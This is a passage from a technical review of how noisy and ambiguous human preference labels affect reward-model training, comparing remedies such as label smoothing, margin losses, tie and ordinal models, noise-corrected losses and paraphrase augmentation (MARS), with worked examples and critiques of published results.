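The fitted margins so far are for a model that learns only what many pairs have in common, but a large network can also learn individual labels. Its margin on each pair is roughly the sum of a shared part, which depends on features found in many pairs, and an individual part, which depends on details of that pair, such as an unusual phrase.

At the start of training, all margins are near zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. If 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, the 80 correctly labeled pairs raise the shared part of the margin with a total weight of 40, and the 20 mislabeled pairs lower it with a total weight of 10. The shared part grows quickly because so many pairs raise it. The individual part grows slowly because only one pair contributes to it.

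The shared part stops growing when the two totals are equal. This happens at a margin of 1.39 in favour of the better response, where each correct label has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.8, so the totals are 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8, or 16 each. The individual parts keep changing, and those of the mislabelled pairs change four times as fast as the others. If training goes on long enough, the mislabelled pairs' margins in favour of the labelled response rise from −1.39 to above zero, and the model then ranks the worse response first on each of them.

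This agrees with the observation that networks fit clean patterns before they memorise noise. Pan and colleagues describe that observation as the basis of many methods for filtering noisy data, but it holds only for scattered errors. When annotators share a bias, their wrong labels follow a pattern, which the model can learn as early as any other.

The model can memorize a pair's label only after training on it, so a low loss on that pair can reflect memorization from the second pass through the data onward, but not during the first. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw a gap between training and validation accuracy on HH-RLHF after the first pass, which is consistent with this explanation.

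The number of passes over the training data varies widely between studies. Duan and colleagues trained their small models for two passes and an 8-billion-parameter model for one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues used eight in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Pan and colleagues allowed up to 600, but trained only a small network on top of fixed features from a larger model. The number of passes at which memorisation begins depends on model size, the learning rate and how distinctive the pairs are, so no single limit suits every case.

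Memorisation also removes a limit on the size of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues study preferences with several levels of strength, such as "slightly better" and "much better". They prove that if a model fits every training label, multiplying all its scores and the thresholds between levels by the same number greater than 1 always reduces the loss. Their proof uses their own loss functions, but the same is true of the Bradley–Terry loss.

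For example, suppose 90 pairs have a margin of 1 and ten mislabelled pairs have a margin of −1. Multiplying every score by c reduces the loss on the 90 pairs towards zero, while the loss on the other ten grows almost in proportion to c. The total loss is lowest when c is log 9, or about 2.2. Once the model has memorised the ten wrong labels, all 100 margins are positive and a larger c always lowers the loss. Further training then keeps enlarging the scores, which makes the model more confident without improving its rankings.

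The ordinary Bradley–Terry model in the same study did make confident errors. It misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.8 points and as much as 20. The model trained with levels of preference made 282 errors, averaging 0.5 points and never exceeding 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues infer that its remaining errors fall on ambiguous pairs. Making fewer errors is a real improvement, but the margins are not directly comparable. The new method includes a penalty that keeps its thresholds small, which tends to make all its scores small, so an error of 0.5 points is minor only if the margins on correctly ranked pairs are much larger.

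### Why validation can miss the damage

Developers usually watch for memorisation by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs. Noisy labels shrink differences in this measure, as close pairs do. If 20% of the held-out labels are reversed at random and memorisation lowers the model's true accuracy from 90% to 85%, measured accuracy falls only from 74% to 71%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the fall is easy to miss, though a large enough held-out set would reveal it.

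When validation labels share the training labels' errors, validation accuracy can rise as the model gets worse. Suppose the validation set has the same composition as the training set with the long false answers. A model that ranks the correct answer first in all 1,000 pairs agrees with 720 labels in the first group and 40 in the second, for a measured accuracy of 76%. The model that has learned the style bonus agrees with 720 and 60, or 78%. A developer who chose the model with the highest validation accuracy would therefore choose the biased one.

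### Experiments with added noise

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by adding errors to a dataset and comparing the resulting reward models. Most add errors at random, which tests for shrinkage and memorisation but not for shared mistakes. They either reverse labels or replace them with random ones. Replacing a two-way label with a coin toss leaves it unchanged half the time, so randomising 25% of the labels reverses only 12.5% of them. A model trained on fully randomised labels has nothing to learn, while one trained on fully reversed labels learns the exact opposite of the intended ranking.

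Afsharrad and colleagues added noise to HelpSteer2 preference labels, which range from −3 to 3. Their best method, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had an average RewardBench accuracy of 0.843 without the noise. They report that it did about as well with 25% of the labels randomised and still learned something useful with 50%. The result at 25% is less surprising because randomising that many labels reverses the preference in only about 11% of pairs and turns another 4% into ties, if each replacement is equally likely to be any of the seven levels. An error rate of 11% shrinks small margins by a little over a fifth and reverses none of them, according to the formula for symmetric flipping.

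In a second test, they moved labels by one level. Accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. Such a change alters the recorded strength of a preference but can't reverse it. Both tests used a loss designed for levels of preference, so the results may not apply to plain Bradley–Terry training.

Duan and colleagues tested plain Bradley–Terry models by training two generations of Gemma, each with about 2 billion parameters, on data with and without 25% label noise. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench and on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback.

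| Model and training pairs | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% noise | Held-out pairs, original labels | Held-out pairs, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Gemma, 40,000 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Second-generation Gemma, 40,000 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| First-generation Gemma, 400,000 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| Second-generation Gemma, 400,000 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 74.5 |

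With ten times as much data, the accuracy lost to noise on RewardBench fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points for the first model and from 8.2 to 1.1 for the second. This is consistent with the shrinkage argument, since random errors should matter less as the estimates become more precise. The held-out pairs support the argument less well, because noise still lowered accuracy on them by 2.6 and 2.1 points with 400,000 pairs, not much less than the 2.8 and 3.3 points with 40,000. Memorisation may explain part of this loss, because these models were trained on the data twice.

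The largest drop in accuracy, for the second-generation model with 40,000 pairs, differed by type of prompt. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.0%, close to chance, on RewardBench's reasoning prompts, but barely changed on ordinary chat prompts, from 96.1% to 95.9%.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With 400,000 pairs, the first-generation model scored 6.6 points higher on reasoning with the noise than without it, and a variant of the loss with softened labels gained 4.7 points on the RewardBench average when trained on 40,000 noisy pairs. Shrinkage can't explain either gain. The evidence that more data helps is stronger than any single figure in the table because the effect appears in both models.

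Experiments that add noise to preference labels start with labels that already contain errors. If a random fraction ε1 of the original labels is wrong and researchers then reverse a random fraction ε2 of all the labels, small reward margins are multiplied by (1 − 2ε1)(1 − 2ε2). For example, if 15% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 25% of all the labels would lower the factor from 0.7 to 0.35. The experiments compare noisy labels with noisier ones, so they don't show how accurate a model would be if all its labels were right.

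Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in three datasets, but scored responses individually instead of in pairs. They measured results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Their method leaves out samples whose labels conflict with those of similar responses. Compared with ordinary training, it raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gap remained with larger models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 72-billion-parameter version raised ordinary training from 0.648 to 0.686 and their method from 0.735 to 0.775.

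These measures make the damage to rankings look larger than it is, because they also penalise predictions that are too close to 0.5. A model that separated good responses from bad ones perfectly, but learned from labels with 20% reversals, would predict 0.8 for good responses and 0.2 for bad ones. On a clean test set with values of 1 and 0, its average error would be 0.2 even though every ranking was right. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average error was 0.273 with ordinary training and 0.074 with the proposed method. Much of that difference could come from overly cautious predictions rather than wrong rankings.

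## Labels and losses that allow for doubt

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats every recorded choice as certain. For a single pair, it keeps widening the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, though by less at each step. Developers can allow for doubt by changing the labels, the loss or the assumed model of how people choose. These changes differ in the gap at which training stops and in whether they can move the decision boundary.

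### Changing the label

Suppose that three of five annotators prefer response A to response B. Let m be A's score minus B's, and let t be the target, meaning the probability that the reward model should give to a choice of A. The loss is

loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m).

Each training step changes m roughly in proportion to t − σ(m). Training therefore raises m while σ(m) is below t, lowers it while σ(m) is above t, and stops changing it at m = log(t / (1 − t)).

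| Label for the 3–2 pair | Target | Change at a margin of zero | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 1 | +0.5 | None, the margin keeps rising |
| Majority choice, flipped | 0 | −0.5 | None, the margin keeps falling |
| Majority choice, smoothed with α = 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.20 |
| Share of the votes | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.41 |

Flipping a label is right only if the label is almost certainly wrong. In the earlier Bayes example, 65% of the labels that the model contradicted were wrong. A target of 0.35 matches this estimate, and training would stop at a margin of −0.62. With flipped labels, training keeps lowering the margin past that point, even for the 35% of pairs whose original labels were right. The best evidence for flipping is still the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, where reversing labels that several filters had rejected raised the average benchmark score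 by 2.8 points.

Label smoothing sets the target to 1 − α for every pair, whether it is close or obvious. If a pair has many labels and a share q of them favour response A, the average target is (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). Randomly reversing labels at rate α gives the same average, so smoothing shrinks the margins and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. It doesn't correct wrong labels, but it limits how confidently a model can memorise them. With α = 0.1, training on a mislabelled pair stops when the margin in favour of the wrong response reaches 2.20.

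The evidence for smoothing is mixed. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs. Smoothing lowered the model's RewardBench average from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised its accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences, from 69.1 to 71.9. With 20% label noise added to another training set, smoothing raised the average over three test sets only from 72.4 to 72.8. *GRAM* (2025) describes smoothing as critical for a generative reward model, which names the better response by writing a label instead of returning a score. It also notes that smoothing has often done little for language models.

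Soft targets taken from vote shares require several votes per pair but no new assumption about errors. If three of five annotators prefer A, the loss with t = 0.6 is the average of the five losses from the separate votes, so training on the share is equivalent to training on each vote separately. But five votes are a small sample. Exactly three of five annotators would choose A 31% of the time if the population were evenly divided, and 20% of the time if four fifths of it preferred A. The model has to average over many similar pairs to distinguish these cases.

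Fang and colleagues compared training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on vote shares with training it on majority labels. With MultiPref data, majority labels gave a higher score on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but a lower one on PPE-P, another preference benchmark (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3 data, vote shares gave higher scores on both benchmarks, by 1.7 and 0.6 points.

Vote shares more consistently improved calibration on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the scores were 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. The majority-label model's probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50%, although it ranked more than half of the pairs correctly.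 After training on HelpSteer3, the scores were 0.267 and 0.285 respectively, both worse than a constant 50%.

Some developers derive soft targets from one annotator's rating of how much better a response is. Afsharrad and colleagues give example targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of preference strength, with which training stops widening the reward margin at 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 respectively. The targets are guesses, because one person's rating of "slightly better" doesn't show that 75% of people would make the same choice.

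### Requiring a minimum margin

Developers can instead leave the label alone and subtract a required margin μ inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(m − μ).

Here m is again the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With a required margin μ, the weight of a pair becomes 1 − σ(m − μ), so training keeps adjusting the scores of pairs that the model ranks correctly but by too little. A fixed μ spreads the scores out without changing their order. If the five votes on the 3–2 pair enter separately, training stops at m = 0.41 with no required margin, at m = 0.73 with μ = 1 and at m = 2.32 with μ = 3.

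Meta tried graded margins for Llama 2 in 2023. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the required margins were 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference.

Accounting for the strength of preferences can change which response a reward model prefers. Suppose that among many equivalent pairs, a third of the annotators find A significantly better and two thirds find B slightly better. Equal weights give A a target of one third and a margin of −0.69. If the strong votes count three times as much, A's target rises to 0.6 and its margin to 0.41, so the model now prefers A. Graded margins have a weaker effect, because at a margin of zero a strong vote has a weight of 0.95 and a slight one 0.73. Whether strong votes should override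 a mild majority depends on whether the ratings reflect how much is at stake for each person or only that some annotators like to use the ends of the scale.

A required margin makes a wrong label more harmful. The table shows the weight of a pair at different margins in favour of the labelled response.

| Margin in favour of the labelled response | Weight, no required margin | Weight, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
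| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The required margin makes little difference while the model still firmly contradicts a wrong label, because the weight can't exceed 1. It does harm once training has brought the two responses to equal scores. By then the weight in ordinary training has fallen by half, but with μ = 3 it stays nearly as high as before until the worse response leads by several points.

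Experiments with added noise don't clearly show this harm. In Li and colleagues' test with 20% label noise, a fixed margin raised the average from 72.4 to 74.0, mainly because of a 4.7-point gain on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell from 71.5% to 70.4%.

### Margins that depend on the pair

A fixed margin does not account for how difficult each pair is. Two methods from 2025, APLOT and γ-PO, adapt the margin to each pair, but in opposite directions. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes γ-PO, gives an example of an ambiguous pair about relieving work stress. One response suggests outdoor sports at weekends and the other stretching during breaks. APLOT would require a large margin here because the responses are similar and their scores close, whereas γ-PO would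 require a small one because the label is uncertain.

APLOT calculates the margin from a cost. For chosen response i and rejected response j, the cost is

C = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(score of i − score of j)),

where similarity compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. Li and colleagues got their best results with γ near 0.5. The method then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, to match the chosen responses in a batch with the rejected ones. A pair's required margin is the sum of its response's costs, weighted by the strength of each match.

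With only one pair in the batch, the margin equals the cost. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 and the model scores the better response 3 points higher. If the label is correct, the required margin is 0.17. If an annotator mislabelled the pair, the score difference is −3 and the required margin rises to 0.63. The method therefore trains harder on a wrong label because the model scored the pair correctly.

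Matching across a batch is also a problem because it compares scores for different prompts, and those scores have no common zero point. Adding an arbitrary constant to all of one prompt's scores would change the margins that APLOT requires.

APLOT still did well in its published tests. The small Gemma model scored 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for ordinary training and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. Li and colleagues took both comparison scores from an earlier paper. With 20% label noise, APLOT averaged 76.2, compared with 72.4 for ordinary training. Most of that gain came from HHH-Alignment, and accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose by only 0.3 points. The advantage was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with APLOT on Skywork's preference data. It scored 92.1 on RewardBench and 71.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 92.5 and 70.1 for Skywork's own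 model of the same size.

Sun and colleagues designed γ-PO for DPO and similar methods, where the margin comes from the policy's implicit reward. It sets the required margins by minimising the sum of the training loss and a penalty for unequal margins. Without the penalty, the loss would be lowest if every required margin fell without limit. The penalty makes the method shift required margin from pairs the policy separates poorly to pairs it separates well.

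They argue that this amounts to label smoothing with a larger α for ambiguous pairs. Their proof assumes that the adjustment to the required margin is much smaller than the policy's margin, which can't hold for a pair whose margin is close to zero. The denominator in the formula for α also reaches zero there, so the argument fails for the most ambiguous pairs.

The evidence for γ-PO comes from trained policies. For example, it raised the length-controlled win rate of a Qwen2.5 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, although the ordinary win rate rose only one point. Each training pair consisted of the responses that an existing reward model scored highest and lowest out of five, so the experiment provides little evidence about human labelling errors.

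Both methods are circular because they use the model's current scores to decide how much to trust the labels that should correct those scores. APLOT gives more weight to labels that conflict with the scores, even when the labels are wrong, while γ-PO gives such labels less weight, even when they are correct and the model hasn't learned them yet. Which method suits a close pair depends on whether the pair is a real tie, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine that.

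### Ties and levels of preference

If annotators can record ties, developers can replace Bradley–Terry with a model that gives ties a probability of their own. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, a difference has to pass a threshold ζ before people notice it. With s as A's score minus B's,

P(A preferred) = σ(s − ζ), P(B preferred) = σ(−s − ζ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the three probabilities proportional to e^(s/2) for A, e^(−s/2) for B and a constant ν for a tie.

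In both models, a recorded tie pulls the two scores together, whichever is higher, and the decision boundary stays at s = 0. A forced choice on the same pair would push the scores apart in a random direction. The models differ when developers discard ties, as HelpSteer3 does before training. Suppose each model gives all three outcomes a probability of one third when s = 0. At s = 1, A then wins 73% of the comparisons that are not ties under Davidson's model, just as under Bradley–Terry. Under Rao and Kupper's, A wins 79%, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on those comparisons would learn a margin of 1.31 instead of 1, so dropping ties would exaggerate the difference but not reverse it.

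The ordinal regression model of Afsharrad and colleagues extends the idea to graded ratings. It assumes that an annotator perceives the score difference plus random noise, and that thresholds divide this noisy difference into rating levels. HelpSteer's scale from −3 to 3 has seven levels and so needs six thresholds. The two nearest zero, −ζ1 and ζ1, enclose a band of indifference where the expected rating is "about the same". With only one threshold on each side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model.

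Training fits the thresholds and scores together by maximising the probability of the recorded levels. Suppose "slightly better" covers impressions from 0.5 to 1.5. Training on such a label moves the margin towards 1, the middle of that range, so it raises a margin of 0.2 and lowers a margin of 3. Under Llama 2's loss, a "slightly better" label could only raise the margin.

The model assumes that all annotators use the same thresholds. This may not hold for HelpSteer3, whose multilingual annotators were more cautious. With shared thresholds, their caution would make the responses appear closer in quality. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested thresholds that could differ between the two directions of preference, but symmetric thresholds usually did better.

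They compared the losses on three base models and two datasets. The table gives averages over the six combinations, calculated from their results.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded margins | 75.4 | 62.8 | 37.7 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 76.8 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Soft targets from rated strength | 73.8 | 59.9 | 34.2 |
| Ordinal model, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 39.3 |

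The ordinal model had the best averages, but it came first in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. It was clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test pairs, its predictions fell within one level of the annotators' rating 72.5% of the time. Models trained with another loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 48.7% at best.

### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

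The Thurstone model gives each response its own variance, which lets it distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences. However, pairwise choices don't determine the scale of the model's means and standard deviations, and because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, that scale can differ between prompts. Pairwise labels therefore can't show that opinions vary more widely on one prompt than on another, no matter how many are collected.

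Fang and colleagues add a judgement of each response on its own. They ask whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ1 and a high threshold τ2. If z1 and z2 are the points at which the standard normal distribution reaches the two shares of positive answers, the standard deviation and the mean are

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 and a mean of 1. If 98% place another response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 1. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the first.

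In the experiments, however, the threshold judgements came from existing reward models or AI judges. Fang and colleagues took one score for each response and checked it against two cut-offs. A single judge's score does not directly show how much people disagree, so the variance may partly measure how hard the judge's score is to predict.

These extra judgements improved accuracy on RewardBench. With MultiPref data, ordinary Bradley–Terry training on vote shares reached 71.7%, the variance model without thresholds 73.2%, and the variance model with thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash 80.4%. On PPE-P, however, the model with thresholds scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 data, it beat Bradley–Terry on both benchmarks, by 4.4 and 0.5 points. The Bradley–Terry models received no scores from an outside judge, so part of the gain may come from the information about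 quality in the judge's scores rather than from modelling variance.

Without thresholds, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. The extra judgements weakened this correlation, and using only half of them kept most of the gain in accuracy. These results support the claim that pairwise labels alone don't separate quality from disagreement, but they don't show that the learned variance matches disagreement among people.

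### Correcting for a known error rate

If annotators reverse their choices at random with a known probability ε, developers can remove the resulting shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this for DPO, and the same algebra works for any Bradley–Terry loss. Let ℓ(m) be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ(−m) the loss for the opposite label. The aim is to find a corrected loss L whose average over random reversals equals the ordinary loss on the true label:

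(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε L(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and then subtracting, gives

L(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This correction does the opposite of label smoothing. Smoothing at α = 0.2 lowers the target from 1 to 0.8, while the correction at ε = 0.2 raises it to 1.33. No probability can equal 1.33, but the average target over conflicting labels can still be a valid probability. For the 3–2 pair, the average target is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 0.67, and training stops at a margin of 0.69 instead of 0.41. The correction leaves a 50% share at 50%, so the decision boundary does not move.

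The correction also magnifies chance variation in the labels, by a factor of 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. When all the labels on a pair agree, the target is above 1, so the correction does not stop a large model from memorising them.

Developers must choose ε, and a value that is too high exaggerates every margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Disagreement rates aren't enough to set ε, because they don't separate mistakes from ties. Developers could get a better estimate by mixing in pairs with one obviously absurd response, where nearly every wrong choice is a slip.

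In experiments with noisy preferences, *Provably Robust DPO* reports clearly higher win rates for its method than for ordinary DPO or DPO with label smoothing, including with Llama 2 7B as the policy. It does not establish how the method compares with flipping labels or adaptive margins. Sun and colleagues test a method called rDPO, but the formula they print for it is label smoothing, which has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign and lacks the denominator. Their results therefore may not show how the corrected loss performs.

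### Leaving out labels that conflict with similar ones

Pan and colleagues drop the assumption of a uniform error rate. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from ratings of single responses and assumes that similar responses deserve similar ratings. For each label i and prediction j in a batch, it calculates

cost = squared distance between the two responses' representations + loss between label i and prediction j.

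Optimal transport then matches labels with predictions to minimise the total mismatch. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the total, where full matching would use every label, so the labels that fit their neighbours worst have no effect on that training step.

Suppose a batch contains five similar good answers, and annotators labelled four as good and one as bad. If the model gives each a 90% probability of being good, the loss from matching a "good" label is about 0.11 and the loss from matching the "bad" one is 2.30, not counting the distances. With κ = 0.8, the method leaves out the "bad" label, and it would do so even if that label were a careful dissenting opinion.

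Pan and colleagues tested each part of the method separately after reversing 20% of the training labels. The table gives R², as in their main results.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Full matching, without distances | 0.123 | 0.401 | 0.684 |
| Full matching, with distances | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Partial matching, without distances | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
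| Partial matching, with distances | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Leaving labels out accounts for most of the improvement. ILDE, the strongest of the other methods tested, reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752, so SelectiveRM's lead over existing techniques is much smaller than its lead over ordinary training.

Another method in the comparison, F-correction, estimates the label error rates and corrects the loss for them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the average error from 0.273 to 0.113, about four fifths of the reduction that SelectiveRM achieved, but raised R² only from 0.642 to 0.668. F-correction therefore achieved most of the reduction in average error without leaving out any labels, as one would expect if ordinary training mainly made the predictions too cautious.

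SelectiveRM also needs an estimate of the noise. Results were best when κ was close to the share of correct labels, and Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to help set it. Their theoretical guarantee covers only the samples that the method keeps, not how well the model predicts ratings for the rest. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. The representations came from existing language models and reward models. The experiments didn't include choices between two responses, so the method's value for preference pairs is still unknown.

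### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of doubt | Suitable remedy | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Near ties | A tie model or ordinal regression | A tie option or graded ratings |
| Random mistakes | A noise-corrected loss, or partial matching | An estimate of the error rate |
| Divided opinion | Vote shares, or a variance model to measure the division | Several votes per pair, and separate human ratings for the variance |
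| Systematic bias | None of these losses alone | Trusted labels on pairs where the bias and quality point in opposite directions |

Using the wrong remedy can make matters worse. In the Great Wall example, where 60% of annotators chose the false answer, vote shares would leave that answer's lead at 0.41. A noise correction with ε = 0.2 would treat the correct votes as partly accidental and widen the lead to 0.69. Partial matching would tend to exclude the correct labels because they conflict with most similar ones. Afsharrad and colleagues found the same limit in practice on Hard pairs, where the flawed response is the more elaborate one. All four losses they compared averaged below 40% accuracy on these pairs, worse than random guessing.

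## Whether to drop close pairs or train on more of them

When a reward model gives two responses nearly equal scores, developers can leave the pair alone, remove it, or make more training data from it. The argument for more data is that the model barely separates close pairs, so further examples should improve its rankings most there. The argument for removal is that annotators are also least reliable on close pairs, so training harder on them mostly adds noise. Li and colleagues favor training harder on close pairs because they consider poor separation of hard pairs a main weakness of ordinary training. Their method, APLOT, requires a wider margin when responses are similar.

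### Making more data from close pairs

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, make the most developed case for training on close pairs. Before each round of training, they score every preference pair with the current reward model and divide a fixed budget of paraphrases among the pairs:

share of a pair = exp(−τ × |margin|) / sum of exp(−τ × |margin|) over all pairs.

A pair with a margin of zero gets the largest share, and τ controls how quickly the share falls as the scores move apart. A small language model then paraphrases the chosen and rejected responses, and the method combines every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one. With two paraphrases of each response, one pair becomes nine, all with the original label.

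The mathematical argument rests on the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss. A pair's weight in training, 1 − σ(m), comes from the first derivative of that loss with respect to the margin m. Differentiating again gives the curvature factor

σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

Where the loss is sharply curved, a small change in the margin makes the labels noticeably less probable, so the labels determine the margin precisely. With n labels on equivalent pairs, the standard error of the fitted margin is about 1 / √(n × curvature factor).

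| Margin | Curvature factor | Standard error from 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.75 |

At a margin of 4, annotators choose the same response about 98% of the time. A hundred such labels hardly distinguish a margin of 4 from one of 5, but the ranking is already settled. At a margin of 0.1, the same number of labels estimates the margin more precisely but leaves the ranking in doubt, so extra labels are more useful there.

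Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a reward model in which only the last layer is trainable. The curvature that a pair adds in any direction of weight change is then its curvature factor times the square of the difference between the two responses' features in that direction.

Their theorem compares the original human pairs with a mixture of human and augmented pairs. It needs two assumptions:

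1. Every human pair has an absolute margin of at least H, and every augmented pair has one of at most A, where A is smaller than H.
2. In every direction, the average squared feature difference of the augmented pairs is at least β times that of the human pairs.

Write c(m) for the curvature factor and α for the share of human pairs in the mixture. The theorem states that, in every direction,

curvature of the mixture ≥ [α + (1 − α)k] × curvature of the human pairs, where k = β × c(A) / c(H).

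If k is above 1, the mixture has more curvature per pair than the human data alone.

### Where the curvature argument falls short

The first assumption is that all the human pairs have margins far from zero, but MARS looks for human pairs with margins near zero to paraphrase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this a simplification and defend it by saying that low-margin pairs are outliers in the main dataset. The two assumptions also restrict each other in a way that greatly weakens the theorem.

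The margin is the feature difference measured in the direction of the model's current weights. In that direction, the average squared difference is at most A² for the augmented pairs and at least H² for the human ones, so the second assumption can hold only if β is at most A²/H². With H = 2 and A = 0.5, β is at most 1/16. The ratio c(A)/c(H) is 2.24, so k is at most 0.14, and the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

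In general, k can exceed 1 only if A² × c(A) is larger than H² × c(H). m² × c(m) rises from 0.06 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.42 at 2, peaks at 0.44 near 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at 4. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a gain when H is 2.4 or less. When H is 4, it can guarantee one only if A is at least about 1.3, which is no longer very close to a tie.

Close pairs can still be useful. The direction that causes the trouble stretches or shrinks all the scores together, which leaves every ranking unchanged, but close pairs can also help a model learn how to weigh one quality against another. Suppose one response is more accurate, the other is much clearer, and the model scores them equally. Their features differ a great deal, even though the differences cancel in the score, so a label on this pair gives information about how people trade accuracy against clarity. Two responses that differ only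 by a comma may also get equal scores, but a label on them has almost no effect on the model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the theory on 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, sorted by absolute margin and split into five groups. The average curvature factor was highest for the closest pairs, but it had to be, because it is calculated from the margin. They also report that the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, which measures curvature in the flattest direction, was larger for close pairs. This would be better evidence, since the eigenvalue also depends on the features. However, a matrix built from 200 pairs has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, and the final layer of the DeBERTa model they used has 1,024 weights. The smallest eigenvalue should be zero unless they first reduced the number of dimensions, so the differences between groups may be rounding error.

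Curvature also measures information only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Random reversals are a fairly mild problem. If annotators reverse 20% of their choices at random, whatever the margin, and the developers know this rate, a label retains 36% of its information at a margin of zero and 19% at a margin of 2, which strengthens the relative case for close pairs. The argument for close pairs fails when annotators share a bias, or when they can't see the difference between two close responses and guess. The formula still assigns each guess a curvature of 0.25, although a guess contains no information about quality.

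The nine paraphrased pairs made from one comparison contain only one human judgement. If the true gap is 0.2, the original label is right about 55% of the time, and when it is wrong, all nine copies are wrong too. A majority of nine independent labels would be right about 62% of the time. The curvature calculation counts nine observations whether or not the labels are independent. Training on paraphrases can usefully make a reward model ignore wording, but it gives no evidence about whether the annotator chose correctly. A clumsy paraphrase may also reverse the order of a close pair by dropping the detail that made one response better.

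*Limited Preference Data?* addresses that last risk by altering the responses' internal representations instead of their text. It reports a guarantee that the synthetic pairs approximately preserve the original order, and it reports that the method scores better on benchmarks than text-based augmentation and generates pairs 18 times as fast. However, if the original pair is mislabeled, preserving its order carries the error into the synthetic pairs.

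The share formula uses the absolute margin, so a pair at −4 gets as few paraphrases as a pair at +4. This limits how often MARS copies labels that the model strongly contradicts, many of which may be wrong. But MARS also generates few paraphrases of correctly labeled pairs that the model confidently misranks, which are the errors developers would most like to fix.

### What the MARS experiments found

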